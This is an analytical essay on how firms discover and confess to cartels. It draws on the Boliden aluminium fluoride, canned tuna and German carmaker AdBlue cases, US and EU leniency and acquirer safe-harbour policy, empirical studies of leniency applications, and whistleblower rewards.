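If the fluoride business changed hands in that transaction, Boliden applied at least a year after the deal closed. That timing would fit discovery during integration better than discovery in due diligence, since a buyer that had found the cartel in 2003 would have had good reason to report it sooner. But we can't tell from the dates who found the evidence or when. Outokumpu might have known already, or Boliden might have learned of the cartel before closing and waited. Aluminium fluoride is therefore a possible but unconfirmed case of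 discovery after closing. The delay after the cartel ended is clearer. On this account, the cartel ended in December 2000 and Boliden applied more than four years later.

Another cartel may have made the parties more alert. At the turn of 2003 and 2004, Boliden sold Outokumpu a business and promised to cover Outokumpu's costs from a copper tubes cartel case, in which the Commission later fined the business's subsidiary €32.6 million. This is a guess, but lawyers who had dealt with one cartel might well have looked for others in the businesses Boliden was acquiring from Outokumpu. A large fine for aluminium fluoride was probably not the main worry, since all the other members of that cartel together paid less than €5 million.

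### What each set of readers can see

| Route | Who reads the files | What they usually get | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due diligence | The buyer's lawyers and advisers | Documents the seller chooses to provide | Emails, current prices, anything the seller withholds |
| Authority's document demand | The companies' own lawyers, then officials | Internal documents about competition in the markets under review | Other products, phone calls, destroyed documents |
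| Integration after closing | The buyer's managers, auditors and lawyers | All surviving records, and the staff | What departing managers knew or took with them |

Due diligence is quick, and the seller largely controls it. A buyer typically reads contracts, accounts and summaries of lawsuits, which may not mention a secret agreement with a competitor. It can rarely search the sales director's emails. But it can ask which trade associations the managers attend, whether the company buys from or sells to its competitors, and why margins held up when demand fell.

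When the buyer and target are competitors, antitrust law also limits what they can tell each other before the deal closes, because they are still separate companies. If the buyer's sales managers studied the target's current prices and the deal then fell through, as the tuna deal did, they would compete against the target knowing those prices. Sharing such information can itself break the law. Companies therefore usually show current prices and customer terms only to a "clean team" of outside advisers and employees with no role in pricing or sales. The team gives the buyer's managers averages or old figures.

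This rule is sensible, but it keeps the evidence from the people most likely to understand it. A sales director who has bid against the target for ten years might see immediately that it never pursued certain customers, a pattern that outside consultants may miss and that an average across all customers can hide completely. In the tuna case, showing the prices to the buyer's American managers would have achieved little, because the head of Chicken of the Sea was in the cartel.

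A second request covers far more of the companies' files than due diligence does, and the companies can't lawfully withhold a document just because it is awkward. But officials ask about markets where the merger might reduce competition, so a cartel in another product may never come up. A buyer with no competing business may not receive a second request at all.

Employees can also destroy the evidence before anyone finds it. While investigating a New York tour bus joint venture, the Justice Department's civil lawyers found signs of evidence destruction at Coach USA, one of the partners. Coach USA's former vice president of information technology was sentenced to 15 months in prison for concealing documents and trying to destroy them.

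After closing, the buyer can search all of the acquired company's records, compare the two companies' prices and interview the staff. It can also replace managers who were in the cartel. But integration takes months, and the cartel may go unnoticed if nobody has been told to look for it. The buyer may also want to keep the sales team that ran it.

If a buyer doesn't find a cartel at a company it acquires, an employee may report it first. The online car auction company EBlock paid $3.3 million over a bid-rigging scheme that allegedly began at a company it had acquired, according to Kellogg Insight's *In a Race to Blow the Whistle, Compliance Culture Matters* (2026). An employee who reported the scheme received the first American antitrust whistleblower reward. Employees who join through an acquisition may know about a cartel long before their new owner does, and they can now earn 15 to 30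 percent of the fine by reporting it.

### Who pays for an inherited cartel

A company that changes owners generally keeps its legal liabilities. If it fixed prices in 2010 and someone buys its shares in 2014, the new owner bears the fine and damages through the company it now owns. The buyer may also be liable in its own right. Simpson Thacher cites the European Commission's decision to hold Goldman Sachs liable for a subsidiary's collusion over power cables because of Goldman's voting rights and influence.

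In the earlier example, where confessing first costs €30 million and exposure costs €130 million, a buyer and a seller would make different choices. Suppose the chance of exposure is 5 percent before the sale and 40 percent afterwards. Silence costs the seller €6.5 million on average (5 percent of €130 million), much less than the €30 million a confession would take off the price. After the sale, silence costs the buyer €52 million on average, so the buyer should confess.

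The buyer also finds confession less embarrassing, for the same reason a new chief executive does. But if it paid a price based on the cartel's profits, confessing means telling its shareholders that it paid too much.

A contract can change these incentives by making the seller reimburse the buyer for any cartel costs, as Boliden promised to do over copper tubes. In the example, this raises the seller's average cost of staying silent to about €56 million, so the seller would do better to confess before the sale. After the sale, however, the buyer has the records and staff but the seller bears the cost, so the buyer is best able to investigate but has less reason to. Sellers can also limit such promises to a few years or a maximum amount.

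Selling to a competitor invites a merger review, which can raise the chance of exposure before closing well above 5 percent. If that chance is 30 percent, staying silent costs the seller €39 million on average, more than confessing would. A private equity buyer with no competing business is more attractive to a seller with a cartel to hide because it brings less scrutiny. Jaspers's Dutch interviews suggest that some owners nonetheless clear up cartel problems before a sale.

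Under Bumble Bee's plea agreement, its fine would rise from $25 million to as much as $81.5 million if the company was sold on certain terms. Cornell and Friel treat the extra $56.5 million as a cost of buying the company, although the Department of Justice specified that a related entity would pay it. Either way, the buyer and seller would have had to negotiate over it when they set the price.

### The safe harbour for acquirers

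The Justice Department has a general safe harbour for buyers that report an acquired company's crimes, but it does not cover antitrust crimes. Under the version announced in October 2023, prosecutors would normally decline to charge a buyer that made its report within 180 days after closing. The department did not want to discourage companies with good compliance programmes from buying companies with bad ones.

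The department added a much narrower version for antitrust in March 2024. WilmerHale's *Antitrust Division's Updated Leniency Policy Impacts Leniency for Acquirors* (2024) reports that the department did so without an announcement or guidance. Under the Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement* chapter for prosecutors, an applicant must meet the ordinary leniency requirements and report the cartel before the deal closes. The parties must also agree to suspend the merger review until the department issues a conditional leniency letter or the marker lapses, or otherwise to delay closing for a period the department chooses.

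These conditions were still in the chapter in January 2026, and the general disclosure policy issued that March left antitrust crimes to the leniency programme, according to Jones Day's *DOJ Announces New Corporate Enforcement Policy With Broader Reach* (2026). A buyer that discovers a cartel after closing therefore has no 180-day grace period and must apply for ordinary leniency promptly and before anyone else.

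Cleary Gottlieb lawyers Nyong'o, Calsyn and Kay (2024) object in *Merger Safe Harbor for Sherman Act Violations Punishes Innocent Acquirors* that few buyers can delay closing for months or years with no predictable end. Chicken of the Sea's leniency gives some idea of how long the wait could be. The press reported its application in October 2015, and Thai Union confirmed the conditional grant only in September 2017. A buyer facing such a delay may abandon the deal, leaving the cartel with the people who run it. The buyer also has to help prove the cartel before closing, when it has the least access to the target's records.

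A worse problem is that the rule rewards buyers for not looking for cartels before closing. A buyer that finds a cartel in due diligence must delay the deal or risk losing leniency. One that asks few questions and finds the same cartel a month after closing can still apply in the ordinary way. Nyong'o and colleagues advise buyers planning such an application to make sure they received no information about the misconduct during due diligence. The promptness rule penalises companies that ignore a warning, but a buyer that doesn't ask about misconduct may not receive one.

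A reasonable argument for requiring disclosure before closing is that officials judge a merger partly by how hard the companies have been competing, and secret collusion makes that evidence misleading. Competitors are also difficult to separate once they have combined. This argument is strong for a deal like Thai Union's but weak for one like Lion's, where no competitor disappears. Requiring the delay only for mergers between competitors would address much of the lawyers' objection.

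Thai Union would probably not have qualified for the safe harbour anyway, because the general conditions exclude deals in which both parties took part in the crime. Lion, which came from outside the industry, looks more like the buyer the policy was meant to help. But even if today's policy had existed in 2010, Lion could have used it only by treating an encouraging market analysis as a reason to delay a $980 million purchase.

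## German carmakers: discovery after a raid in another market

On 23 June 2016 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, raided six companies over how carmakers and their suppliers bought steel. Eleven days later Volkswagen, one of the six, applied to the European Commission for leniency over its separate talks with Daimler and BMW about cleaning diesel exhaust. The raid may have prompted Volkswagen's application, as newspapers suggested, but Daimler had reported the same talks more than six months before the raid.

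### An agreement not to clean too well

Carmakers remove most of the nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting it with a urea solution sold as AdBlue. Drivers have to refill the AdBlue tank, which they tend to see as an unnecessary cost, according to the law firm Portolano Cavallo's *For the first time, the European Commission fines car manufacturers for collusion*. A bigger tank needs fewer refills but adds weight and takes up space.

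Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen and Volkswagen's subsidiaries Audi and Porsche met regularly as the "circle of five". According to the European Commission's official summary of the case, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), they agreed on 25 June 2009 to use small AdBlue tanks that would last 10,000 km between refills. They assumed a car would use 0.8 to 1.0 litres of AdBlue per 1,000 km, which for most manufacturers meant a tank of 8 to 10 litres.

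The agreement about tanks therefore also affected pollution. Suppose one carmaker injected 2 litres of AdBlue per 1,000 km to get cleaner exhaust. A 10-litre tank would run dry after 5,000 km, so its customers would have to refill twice as often as its competitors' customers, or it would have to fit a tank twice the size. The companies knew that more AdBlue would clean exhaust better in some real driving conditions, but they signalled to each other that they would not try to do better than the law required.

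The carmakers did not fix prices, costs or quantities. Because the European Commission had never before treated collusion over technical development alone as a cartel, it reduced every fine by 20 percent. It did not decide whether the cars met emission standards, and it found no sign that the companies had coordinated their use of defeat devices, which are designed to cheat emissions tests.

The tanks in the companies' cars stayed much larger than the ones they had discussed, and at a meeting on 1 October 2014 they confirmed that they could not agree on a uniform size. The Commission treats that meeting as the end of the cartel. The agreement's failure was no defence, because EU law bans this kind of agreement because of its purpose, regardless of its effect.

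Much of what the carmakers discussed was lawful. The European Commission's competition department, in a letter to the companies (*Case AT.40178*, 2021), raised no objection to a standard AdBlue filler neck, shared quality standards for the fluid or joint work on dosing software. But agreeing on the size of the AdBlue tank was illegal, and the same engineer could have agreed on both the filler neck and the tank size in one day.

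The contacts also involved far more people than in the Christie's case, where the chairmen tried to keep the secret among four. Fin24's *German carmakers colluded on diesel emissions* (2017) cites a *Der Spiegel* report that more than 200 employees had sat on 60 working groups covering every part of the car. The companies told the Commission that they had organised the circle's meetings to avoid competition problems. Many people outside the conspiracy must have known about the meetings. For a lawyer at Daimler or Volkswagen, discovery probably meant recognising that discussing one of the many subjects on the agenda was illegal.

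### Daimler filed first

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 June 2009 | The carmakers agree on small AdBlue tanks |
| 1 October 2014 | The cartel ends |
| 9 December 2015 | Daimler reports it and asks for immunity |
| 23 June 2016 | The Bundeskartellamt raids carmakers over steel |
| 4 July 2016 | Volkswagen applies for leniency |
| July 2017 | *Der Spiegel* reveals Volkswagen's confession |
| October 2017 | The Commission inspects BMW, Daimler, Audi and Volkswagen |
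| 8 July 2021 | The Commission fines Volkswagen and BMW |

Some press reports, including The Irish Times' *Volkswagen, Daimler in crisis meetings over cartel claims*, place Daimler's approach in 2014. The Commission's date is more reliable because the Commission received the application. Daimler kept the application quiet for almost two years. Its finance chief, Bodo Uebber, confirmed it on 20 October 2017, according to Automobil Produktion's *Hoffnung auf Strafnachlass*.

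It is unclear what prompted Daimler to confess. Daimler applied for leniency 14 months after the cartel ended, so it had not just caught the cartel in progress. The application also came less than three months after American regulators accused Volkswagen of cheating on diesel emissions tests, which gave any carmaker's lawyers good reason to read their own engineers' correspondence about exhaust.

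Daimler was also already involved in the truck cartel case. The Commission had raided the truck makers in January 2011 after MAN confessed, and Daimler eventually got a leniency reduction of only 30 percent and a fine of €1.01 billion, the largest in the case, according to the European Commission (2016). Because MAN had confessed first, Daimler might well have searched its car business for similar conduct. If so, its confession about cars also began with a raid in another market, but this is a guess from the dates.

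Immunity saved Daimler about €727 million. Volkswagen got a 45 percent leniency reduction and paid €502 million. The reduction was worth between €410 million and €500 million, depending on how the Commission combined it with a 10 percent settlement discount. BMW got no leniency reduction and paid €373 million.

The carmakers were partners as well as competitors, so confessing also put their joint projects at risk, a problem that did not arise in the earlier cases. The Irish Times reported that BMW retaliated by calling off several projects with Daimler, including a merger of their car-sharing services and joint purchasing of components. An unnamed BMW source described the cooperation as "totally damaged". The two companies nevertheless merged their car-sharing services in 2019.

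### What the steel raid gave Volkswagen

The evidence that the steel raid led to Volkswagen's confession comes from the press. OCCRP's *EU Investigating Five German Carmakers For Economic Cartel* reports that evidence of the carmakers' talks was allegedly among the files investigators seized. A paper in the German Bundestag cites a report in *Die Welt* that investigators first came across signs of large-scale collusion on the day of the raid.

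Neither account identifies the document or the person at Volkswagen who understood it. The raid concerned purchasing, and a steel buyer's emails would not normally contain much about the AdBlue tanks, which engineers had discussed. But the working groups reportedly dealt with suppliers and component prices as well as technology, so a document about one group could have led a reader to the others.

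Eleven days is long enough to find one alarming document and reserve a place in the leniency queue, but far too short to investigate talks that, by Volkswagen's reported account, went back 14 years. Consistent with this, Volkswagen kept sending the authorities documents. They received a new set in July 2017, and Reuters' *German cartel authorities receive more documents from VW* cites a *Der Spiegel* report that it was the seventh submission about the alleged collusion since June 2016.

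But the same dates would also fit if Volkswagen already knew about the talks. Its lawyers might have come across them earlier, perhaps while dealing with the emissions scandal, and decided to say nothing. They would then have learned nothing new from the raid, but it would have changed their advice. They may also have doubted that the talks were illegal, because the Commission had never punished a purely technical cartel, and a search by 50 agents could have made them less willing to risk staying silent.

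When Volkswagen's lawyers discussed the chance that the Commission would find out about the cartel, the Commission had already known for months from Daimler's leniency application. Because that application was secret, Volkswagen's managers could not have known how much worse their position was.

The steel investigation continued separately. The Bundeskartellamt eventually fined carmakers over their steel purchases and dropped its cases against three component suppliers and an industry association, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *German car manufacturers fined for anticompetitive practices in the purchase of steel*.

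### Why one raid exposes another cartel

Firms that collude in one market often do so in others. *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement* (Zhou, 2016) reports that 82 percent of the leniency applications the Commission received over 19 years concerned markets in which at least one cartel member had also colluded elsewhere. The same sales director may manage two products, or two competitors that have learned to trust each other over one product may collude on another.

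After a raid, a firm's lawyers read the files the inspectors took, because they need to know what is in them. Officials are reading them at the same time, so the firm has to recognise the second cartel before they do. In the tuna case, the Justice Department's merger lawyers seem to have recognised the cartel first. A bribery inquiry can turn up a cartel in much the same way, but the firm may be the only one reading the files.

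Raids also prompt employees to talk, as a bribery scandal can. The firm's lawyers soon interview staff, often the same managers who handle the other product, and staying silent is obviously risky.

Fear of exposure can lead a firm to confess even if nobody discovers anything. In the earlier example, a firm should confess if the chance of exposure is above about 23 percent. Suppose it puts the chance that officials will find its second cartel at 5 percent, and the chance that another member will confess at 10 percent. If these risks are independent, the combined chance of exposure is 14.5 percent (1 − 0.95 × 0.90), and the firm stays silent. After a raid in a related market, it raises its estimates to 15 and 20 percent. Neither risk alone would justify a confession, but the combined chance is now 32 percent (1 − 0.85 × 0.80), which is above the threshold.

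The firm's partners can make the same calculation, which is a further reason to hurry.

### Rewards and penalties for a second cartel

American policy adds to these pressures. Zhou describes two rules that link a firm's treatment in one market to what it reports in another:

- Under Amnesty Plus, a firm that faces prosecution for one cartel, and has no leniency for it, can get a lower penalty there by applying for leniency over a different cartel.
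- Under Penalty Plus, a firm that fails to report the other cartel risks a higher fine if the authorities later discover it.

These incentives could be strong. Suppose the example firm has been caught in one cartel and is the only firm considering whether to report a second. Confessing to the second costs it €30 million in damages, and exposure costs €130 million. If Amnesty Plus takes €20 million off the fine for the first cartel, confessing costs a net €10 million, and the threshold falls from 23 percent to about 8 percent (10/130). If Penalty Plus also adds €40 million to the cost of exposure, the threshold falls to about 6 percent (10/170).

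The rules should also affect discovery, because they give a firm that has been caught once a financial reason to search its other products. It can get a discount for reporting what it finds, and it may pay heavily for what it misses. Without such rules, a general counsel could reasonably want the lawyers to finish with the first cartel before looking for others.

But Penalty Plus can also discourage reporting. Zhou cites a theoretical paper by Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall (2015), which shows that requiring firms under investigation in one market to state whether they are colluding in others can reduce leniency applications in those other markets. One possible reason is that leniency depends on distrust between cartel members, which the question may reduce. If two firms are partners in a second cartel and neither reports it when officials ask, each has some evidence that the other intends to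 keep quiet.

A firm that runs two cartels may also decide not to report the first because doing so invites questions about the second. Suppose cartel A has a 25 percent chance of being exposed and cartel B has a 10 percent chance. Confessing to either would cost the firm €30 million, and exposure would cost it €130 million. Under Penalty Plus, officials ask about B once they know about A, and a firm that hides B pays an extra €100 million if B is exposed.

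| What the firm reports | Average cost without Penalty Plus | Average cost with Penalty Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cartel | €45.5 million | €48 million |
| A only | €43 million | €53 million |
| Both cartels | €60 million | €60 million |

The rule changes the firm's best choice from reporting A and hiding B to hiding both. Hiding both costs slightly more under the rule, because A may be exposed anyway and officials would then ask about B. But if B also had a 25 percent chance of exposure, the firm would do best to report both, with or without the rule. The rule is most likely to do harm when a firm expects one cartel to be exposed and thinks another is safe.

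The Commission has neither rule. The OECD recommended in 2001 that it adopt Amnesty Plus, but the Commission did not. When Zhou wrote, only the United States, Canada, Brazil and Poland appeared to have such programmes.

### What the European data show

Zhou tested whether raids prompt confessions in other markets, using 96 Commission decisions from October 1996 to December 2014 that covered 127 cartels. Zhou excluded cartels with a member under investigation in the United States. The Justice Department keeps the start dates of its investigations secret, so a confession prompted by an American case could be mistaken for one prompted by a European raid. This left a main sample of 81 cartels, and the regressions use 69 of them, with 314 firms.

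Of 176 applications from cartels whose members also colluded in other markets, 78 (44 percent) came within six months of a raid in one of those markets. That share needs to be compared with what chance alone would produce. If the Commission had raided some related market once a year, about half of all dates would fall within six months of a raid, and the 44 percent would not be evidence that raids prompt applications.

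Zhou's weekly data provide a better comparison. Each observation shows whether a firm in a given cartel that had not yet applied for leniency did so that week. Firms applied in about 0.1 percent of observations before an investigation opened in a related market and about 0.3 percent afterwards. Over a year, the chance of applying would be roughly 5.5 percent at the first rate and 14 percent at the second.

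The raw rate nearly tripled, but the firm's own cartel was also more likely to be under investigation in the later weeks (82 percent of them, up from 64 percent). More of the later weeks probably also fell after 2002, when the Commission began to guarantee immunity to the first firm that confessed before an investigation.

To allow for such differences, Zhou used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that something will happen in a given period if it has not happened yet. The weekly chance of applying is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where *z* adds up the effects of raids, leniency rules, earlier applications, the firm's history, the state of the economy and the time elapsed. A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds of applying by *e*, or about 2.7. The table gives the coefficients for raids in other markets with all of these controls included.

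| Whom the raid in the other market affects | All weeks | Before an investigation into the firm's own cartel | During that investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm and a fellow cartel member | 2.84 | 2.52 | 3.54 |
| The firm, but no fellow member | 4.07 | 2.70 | 6.19 |
| A fellow member, but not the firm | 1.31 | 1.15 | 1.52 |

All three coefficients for the full period are statistically significant at the 5 percent level. A raid on the firm and a fellow member appears to multiply the odds of applying for leniency by about 17. But an investigation into a cartel had no significant effect on the rate of applications in that cartel. Zhou concludes that investigations in one market lead to confessions in others.

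The direction of this result is plausible, but there are reasons to doubt its size. The estimate of 17 is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.1 to 260. The middle column matters most for finding hidden cartels, because it covers the weeks before the Commission began investigating the cartel. In that column, two of the three coefficients are significant only at the 10 percent level and the third is not significant. Zhou's summary figures imply that firms made only about 40 applications in those weeks, which is very few for a model that estimates more than 30 coefficients.

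The coefficients can also mislead when read on their own, because the model separately includes the number of raids on the firm, and more raids go with fewer applications. A firm's first raid in another market changes both variables at once. If the raid hits no fellow member, the 4.07 in the table is combined with about −3.45 from the count of raids. The net effect of about 0.62 raises the odds by 85 percent, far less than the nearly sixtyfold increase that 4.07 alone would imply. If the raid also hits a fellow member, the net effect is negative.

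Raids and applications can also have a common cause. Suppose a firm searches all its products, finds two cartels, and reports them three months apart. The Commission raids the first market after the first report, so the raid appears to have prompted the second report, although both reports came from the firm's own search. When Zhou controlled for applications in other markets, before adding the other controls, the coefficient for raids affecting the firm and a fellow cartel member became negative and insignificant. Firms that had already confessed to another cartel with some of the same partners were much more likely to apply. We would expect this if firms that start looking find more than one cartel, or if firms that have confessed once see little reason not to confess again.

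Zhou suggests that Europe may not need Amnesty Plus or Penalty Plus, since raids there already seem to bring in confessions from other markets. But a study of Europe alone can't show how many more confessions such rules would produce. Zhou also recommends that authorities announce their raids quickly, as the Commission does, so that members of undiscovered cartels in other markets hear about them. This makes sense for firms that the inspectors did not visit, but Volkswagen was raided itself and did not need an announcement. It filed on 4 July 2016, the day before The Local's *VW, Daimler raided as part of antitrust investigation* (2016) reported the steel raid.

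### New knowledge or new fear?

Even if raids cause confessions in other markets, Zhou's data cannot show whether the firms had just discovered those cartels, because the data do not include when a firm's lawyers or directors first learned of the cartel. The Commission's decisions record when a cartel began, when the inspectors arrived and when each firm applied.

A firm whose lawyers found a cartel while reading the files after a raid would therefore look the same as one whose chief executive had known about it for ten years and then became afraid, and Volkswagen could have been either.

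Zhou offers two explanations for the results, and both assume the firm already knows about its other cartel. Firms may expect the Commission to look at their other markets next and want to apply for leniency first. Or the profits from two cartels may depend on each other, so the collapse of one makes the other harder to sustain.

Raids on a fellow cartel member in another market can partly test whether a firm confesses out of fear or because it has discovered its own cartel. If the firm did not collude in that market, inspectors take none of its files, so its lawyers have no seized documents to read. A confession that follows looks more like fear than discovery. The coefficient of 1.31 for the full period gives the fear explanation some support, but the estimate for the weeks before an investigation into the firm's own cartel is too imprecise to show any effect. The raid could also lead to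 discovery if a careful general counsel reads about it in the newspaper and orders a search.

A better test would compare small firms, whose owners run the cartel themselves, with large groups, whose lawyers may know nothing about it. Fear should affect both, but only the large groups have much left to discover. If raids prompted many more confessions from large groups, after allowing for the size of the fines, discovery would be the more likely explanation.

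The best evidence would be the dates on which companies discovered their cartels. Because of the 2022 promptness rule, the Justice Department should now have many of the dates missing from Zhou's study. It could publish how long before or after a related raid each company made its discovery, without naming the companies.

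## Who in the firm finds out first

Stolt-Nielsen is the only one of the nine companies below where we can name the first person outside the conspiracy to learn of the cartel. At Bumble Bee, that person was apparently an employee who stayed anonymous.

| Company | Who learned first | What they saw | Whom they told | Who decided to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolt-Nielsen | Paul O'Brien, general counsel | An anonymous copy of a memo about colluding with Odfjell | Samuel Cooperman, a founder of the cartel | Cooperman hired the lawyer who sought amnesty, with the board's permission |
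| Bumble Bee | An anonymous employee, then Eric Lindberg of its owner, Lion Capital | Signs of price talks with competitors, which the employee described in a letter | The employee told Lindberg, who told the chief executive, a conspirator | Nobody |
| Christie's | Possibly its chairman for the Americas in 1995, otherwise its lawyers around the end of 1999 | The arrangement with Sotheby's, then Davidge's file | Unknown in 1995; the lawyers gave the file to the Justice Department | Unknown |
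| Chicken of the Sea | Unknown, though government lawyers probably saw the evidence first | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Volkswagen | Unknown, perhaps lawyers reading files after the steel raid | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Lufthansa | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, presumably someone at the parent company |
| MAN, Boliden Odda, Daimler | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

We know about O'Brien and Lindberg because their cases went to court. Stolt-Nielsen had to fight for its amnesty, and Bumble Bee's customers sued its owner. A company whose general counsel found a cartel and reported it to the authorities within days would rarely have to explain in public how it happened. O'Brien and Lindberg may therefore have had worse results than most people who discover a cartel.

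### Evidence, recognition and power

Few people in a company can expose a cartel, because they have to see the evidence, recognise what it means and have enough authority to act.

| Position | Access to evidence | Ability to recognise it | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior employee who carried out instructions | Often good, but only for one part of the cartel | Poor without training | Very little inside the company |
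| In-house lawyer | Depends on what others pass on | Good | Can investigate, but usually needs the board's approval to confess |
| Compliance staff | Can search emails and phone records | Good if they know the industry | Must persuade someone more senior |
| New executive | Can ask for almost anything | Varies | Considerable |
| Buyer | Poor before closing, good afterwards | Good if antitrust lawyers are looking | Considerable after closing |
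| Independent director | Mostly what managers choose to present | Varies | Can vote to investigate or to dismiss the chief executive |

The employees who handle the evidence tend to have the least authority. In the tanker cartel, an Odfjell executive emailed a subordinate two numbers and told him to bid above them. If the subordinate knew nothing else, this would have looked like an ordinary pricing instruction. At Sotheby's, assistants recorded Taubman's meetings with Tennant in calendars that prosecutors later used, but a breakfast with another chairman would not by itself have suggested a crime.

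A lawyer may not recognize a cartel either, as Nannes's doubts about the Stolt-Nielsen memo show. O'Brien had the advantage of knowing the company from the inside, and new executives and buyers usually lack that knowledge at first. A company could hire an industry veteran, but where executives move between competitors, as they did in canned tuna, the veteran may come from another member of the cartel.

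O'Brien and Lindberg both took their evidence to a conspirator. This is an easy mistake to make, because the manager who runs the business is the obvious person to ask about a suspicious document. A company can reduce the risk by requiring staff to report any suspicion of a cartel to outside lawyers or an independent director first.

A rule about whom to tell about a suspected cartel could matter more than training people to recognise one. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that someone outside the cartel sees evidence of it, a 50 percent chance that this person recognises it, and a 20 percent chance that the evidence then reaches someone innocent who can act. The chance that all three happen is 6 percent. Training that raised the chance of recognition to 80 percent would increase the overall chance to about 10 percent, while a rule that raised the chance of the evidence reaching the right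 person to 60 percent would increase it to 18 percent.

### Do independent directors discover cartels?

Independent directors sit on the board but have no executive job in the company. Campello, Ferrés and Ormazabal (2017), in *Whistleblowers on the Board?*, studied 191 listed American companies that 41 authorities prosecuted for involvement in 199 cartels between 2002 and 2012. Counting each combination of company, cartel and jurisdiction as one case, the companies applied for leniency in 53 of 579 cases, or about 9 percent.

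They then estimated how a company's chance of applying for leniency varied with its share of independent directors, after allowing for its finances, other features of its board, and characteristics of the cartel, such as its length and number of members. In their 2015 draft, a 15-point higher share, or one or two more independent directors on a board of ten, went with a chance of applying that was about 2.2 percentage points higher. That is an increase of about a quarter for the average company.

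The 53 applications probably reflect fewer than 53 decisions. Tecumseh, which makes refrigeration compressors, applied in the United States, the EU and Brazil after a single internal investigation, so it could count three times. Companies with more independent directors may also have better legal departments, and the study did not measure the quality of those departments.

Campello and colleagues argue that independent directors gain little from a cartel and suffer when it comes out. In the year after news of a prosecution, directors of the companies involved left 11.3 percent of their seats at other companies that had done nothing wrong. That was 1 to 4 percentage points higher than the rate for other directors, depending on the comparison group. Compared with other directors, they also lost nearly one percentage point more of the shareholder vote.

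These losses give directors a good reason to limit a scandal that has already started, but a weaker reason to report a cartel that is still secret, because reporting it causes the publicity that leads directors to lose board seats. Suppose a director cares only about reputation, and confessing first would halve the damage. Reporting is then worthwhile only if the chance that the cartel will be exposed anyway is above 50 percent, compared with about 23 percent for the company in the earlier example.

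Most of the other evidence also suggests that directors decide what to do about cartels more often than they discover them. Campello and colleagues write in a later summary, *Whistleblowers on the board*, that companies with more independent directors are more likely to apply "during the course of cartel prosecutions". Their main example is Crompton, whose independent board chose to investigate and report the company's antitrust violations. But Crompton got a reduced fine rather than immunity for its part in a rubber chemicals cartel, and the Justice Department's Scott Hammond praised it in a speech about the value of being the second company to cooperate.

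The 2015 draft also found no link between the share of independent directors and a company's chance of being in a prosecuted cartel. If independent directors often discovered and reported cartels, we might expect more prosecutions at companies with more of them. But they could also stop some cartels from forming, which would hide the effect.

Some evidence, however, suggests that directors can discover cartels. Tecumseh's board directed the investigation that uncovered its managers' price-fixing, although Campello and colleagues do not explain why the board acted. They also found that cartels ended sooner when the companies in them had more independent directors. The directors may have discovered these cartels, or having them on the board may have made managers nervous enough to stop.

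A director who suspects a cartel may have to raise it in front of a conspirator, because the chief executive also chaired the board in 85 percent of the sample. Independent directors therefore probably hear about most cartels from someone else, and are then somewhat more willing than managers to have the firm confess.

### Which companies confess

*Who Blows the Whistle on Cartels?* (Jiménez, Ojeda-Cabral and Ordóñez-de-Haro, 2023) compares whole companies rather than the people inside them. It covers 132 cartels that the European Commission punished between 1996 and 2020, involving 683 corporate groups (a parent company and any subsidiaries that took part). About 18 percent of the groups confessed first, and about half applied for leniency later.

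A corporate group was more likely to confess first if it owned a larger share of the firms in the cartel. Jiménez and colleagues think this is because such a group has more to lose from fines. A group with several subsidiaries in a cartel may also be more likely to discover it, since more employees and files are involved.

But part of the link between ownership share and applying first is arithmetic, because only one group can be first. If two single-firm groups form a cartel, each owns half the firms, and each has a 50 percent chance of being first if one of them is certain to confess. With ten such groups, both figures fall to 10 percent. Arithmetic is probably not the whole explanation, though, because ownership share also predicts which groups apply later, and several groups in a cartel can do that.

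Groups the Commission named as ringleaders were less likely than others to confess first, especially when they faced large fines. Once another cartel member had confessed, they were more likely than other groups to follow. Perhaps the conspirators in these groups were more senior, which would leave fewer innocent people with the authority to report them.

A simpler explanation is that the Commission denied ringleaders the programme's full benefits until 2002, and about 31 of the roughly 40 ringleaders in the sample came under those earlier rules, from 1996. The ringleader label may also depend on who confesses, because the first applicant supplies much of the evidence and has no reason to describe itself as the leader.

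Under the 2002 rules, repeat offenders were more likely to confess first. This could mean that companies search harder after authorities have caught them once, or just that their lawyers know how leniency works. Bid-rigging cartels were less likely to be revealed through a leniency application. Jiménez and colleagues suggest that a company confessing to bid-rigging may expose itself to corruption charges that leniency does not cover.

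Like the data in Zhou's study, these data record when companies applied for leniency but not when anyone inside them found out about the cartel. If a ringleader waited to apply, its directors may not have known about the cartel, or they may have known and hoped to get away with it.

### Going around the company

An employee who can't get the company to act can go straight to the authorities. The United States has offered personal leniency since 1994, so a sales manager who took part in a cartel can apply alone and avoid prosecution. Leniency is little use to an assistant who saw the evidence but did nothing illegal, and whose main worry is probably losing their job.

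The Criminal Antitrust Anti-Retaliation Act allows employees punished for reporting a cartel to complain to the US Department of Labor and seek reinstatement and back pay. It does not protect someone who planned and initiated the crime. A 2019 EU directive requires companies with at least 50 employees to set up secure reporting channels and protect whistleblowers, according to *How to Adjust Internal Reporting for the DOJ Antitrust Whistleblower Era*, by the Pillsbury lawyers Krotoski and Sidhu (2025). Neither law can do much to help a whistleblower find another job in a small industry where most of the other employers belonged to the cartel.

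Money can compensate for some of that risk. On 8 July 2025 the Justice Department launched its first rewards program for people who report antitrust crimes. The program relies on an existing law that lets the US Postal Service pay for information about postal offences, so the cartel must somehow affect the Postal Service. This requirement is easy to meet: in a March 2026 speech, Glad explained that the used-car scheme at EBlock qualified because it involved sending car titles through the mail.

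The main terms are as follows:

- The information must be voluntary and original, and lead to a criminal recovery of at least $1 million.
- Several informants can share the reward of 15 to 30 percent.
- Informants can start anonymously, through a lawyer.
- People who took part in the cartel can qualify, unless they coerced others or clearly led or originated it.

The last rule excludes many of the senior people Stephan found running cartels, but not the junior staff who carried out their instructions and had the least power to do anything inside the company.

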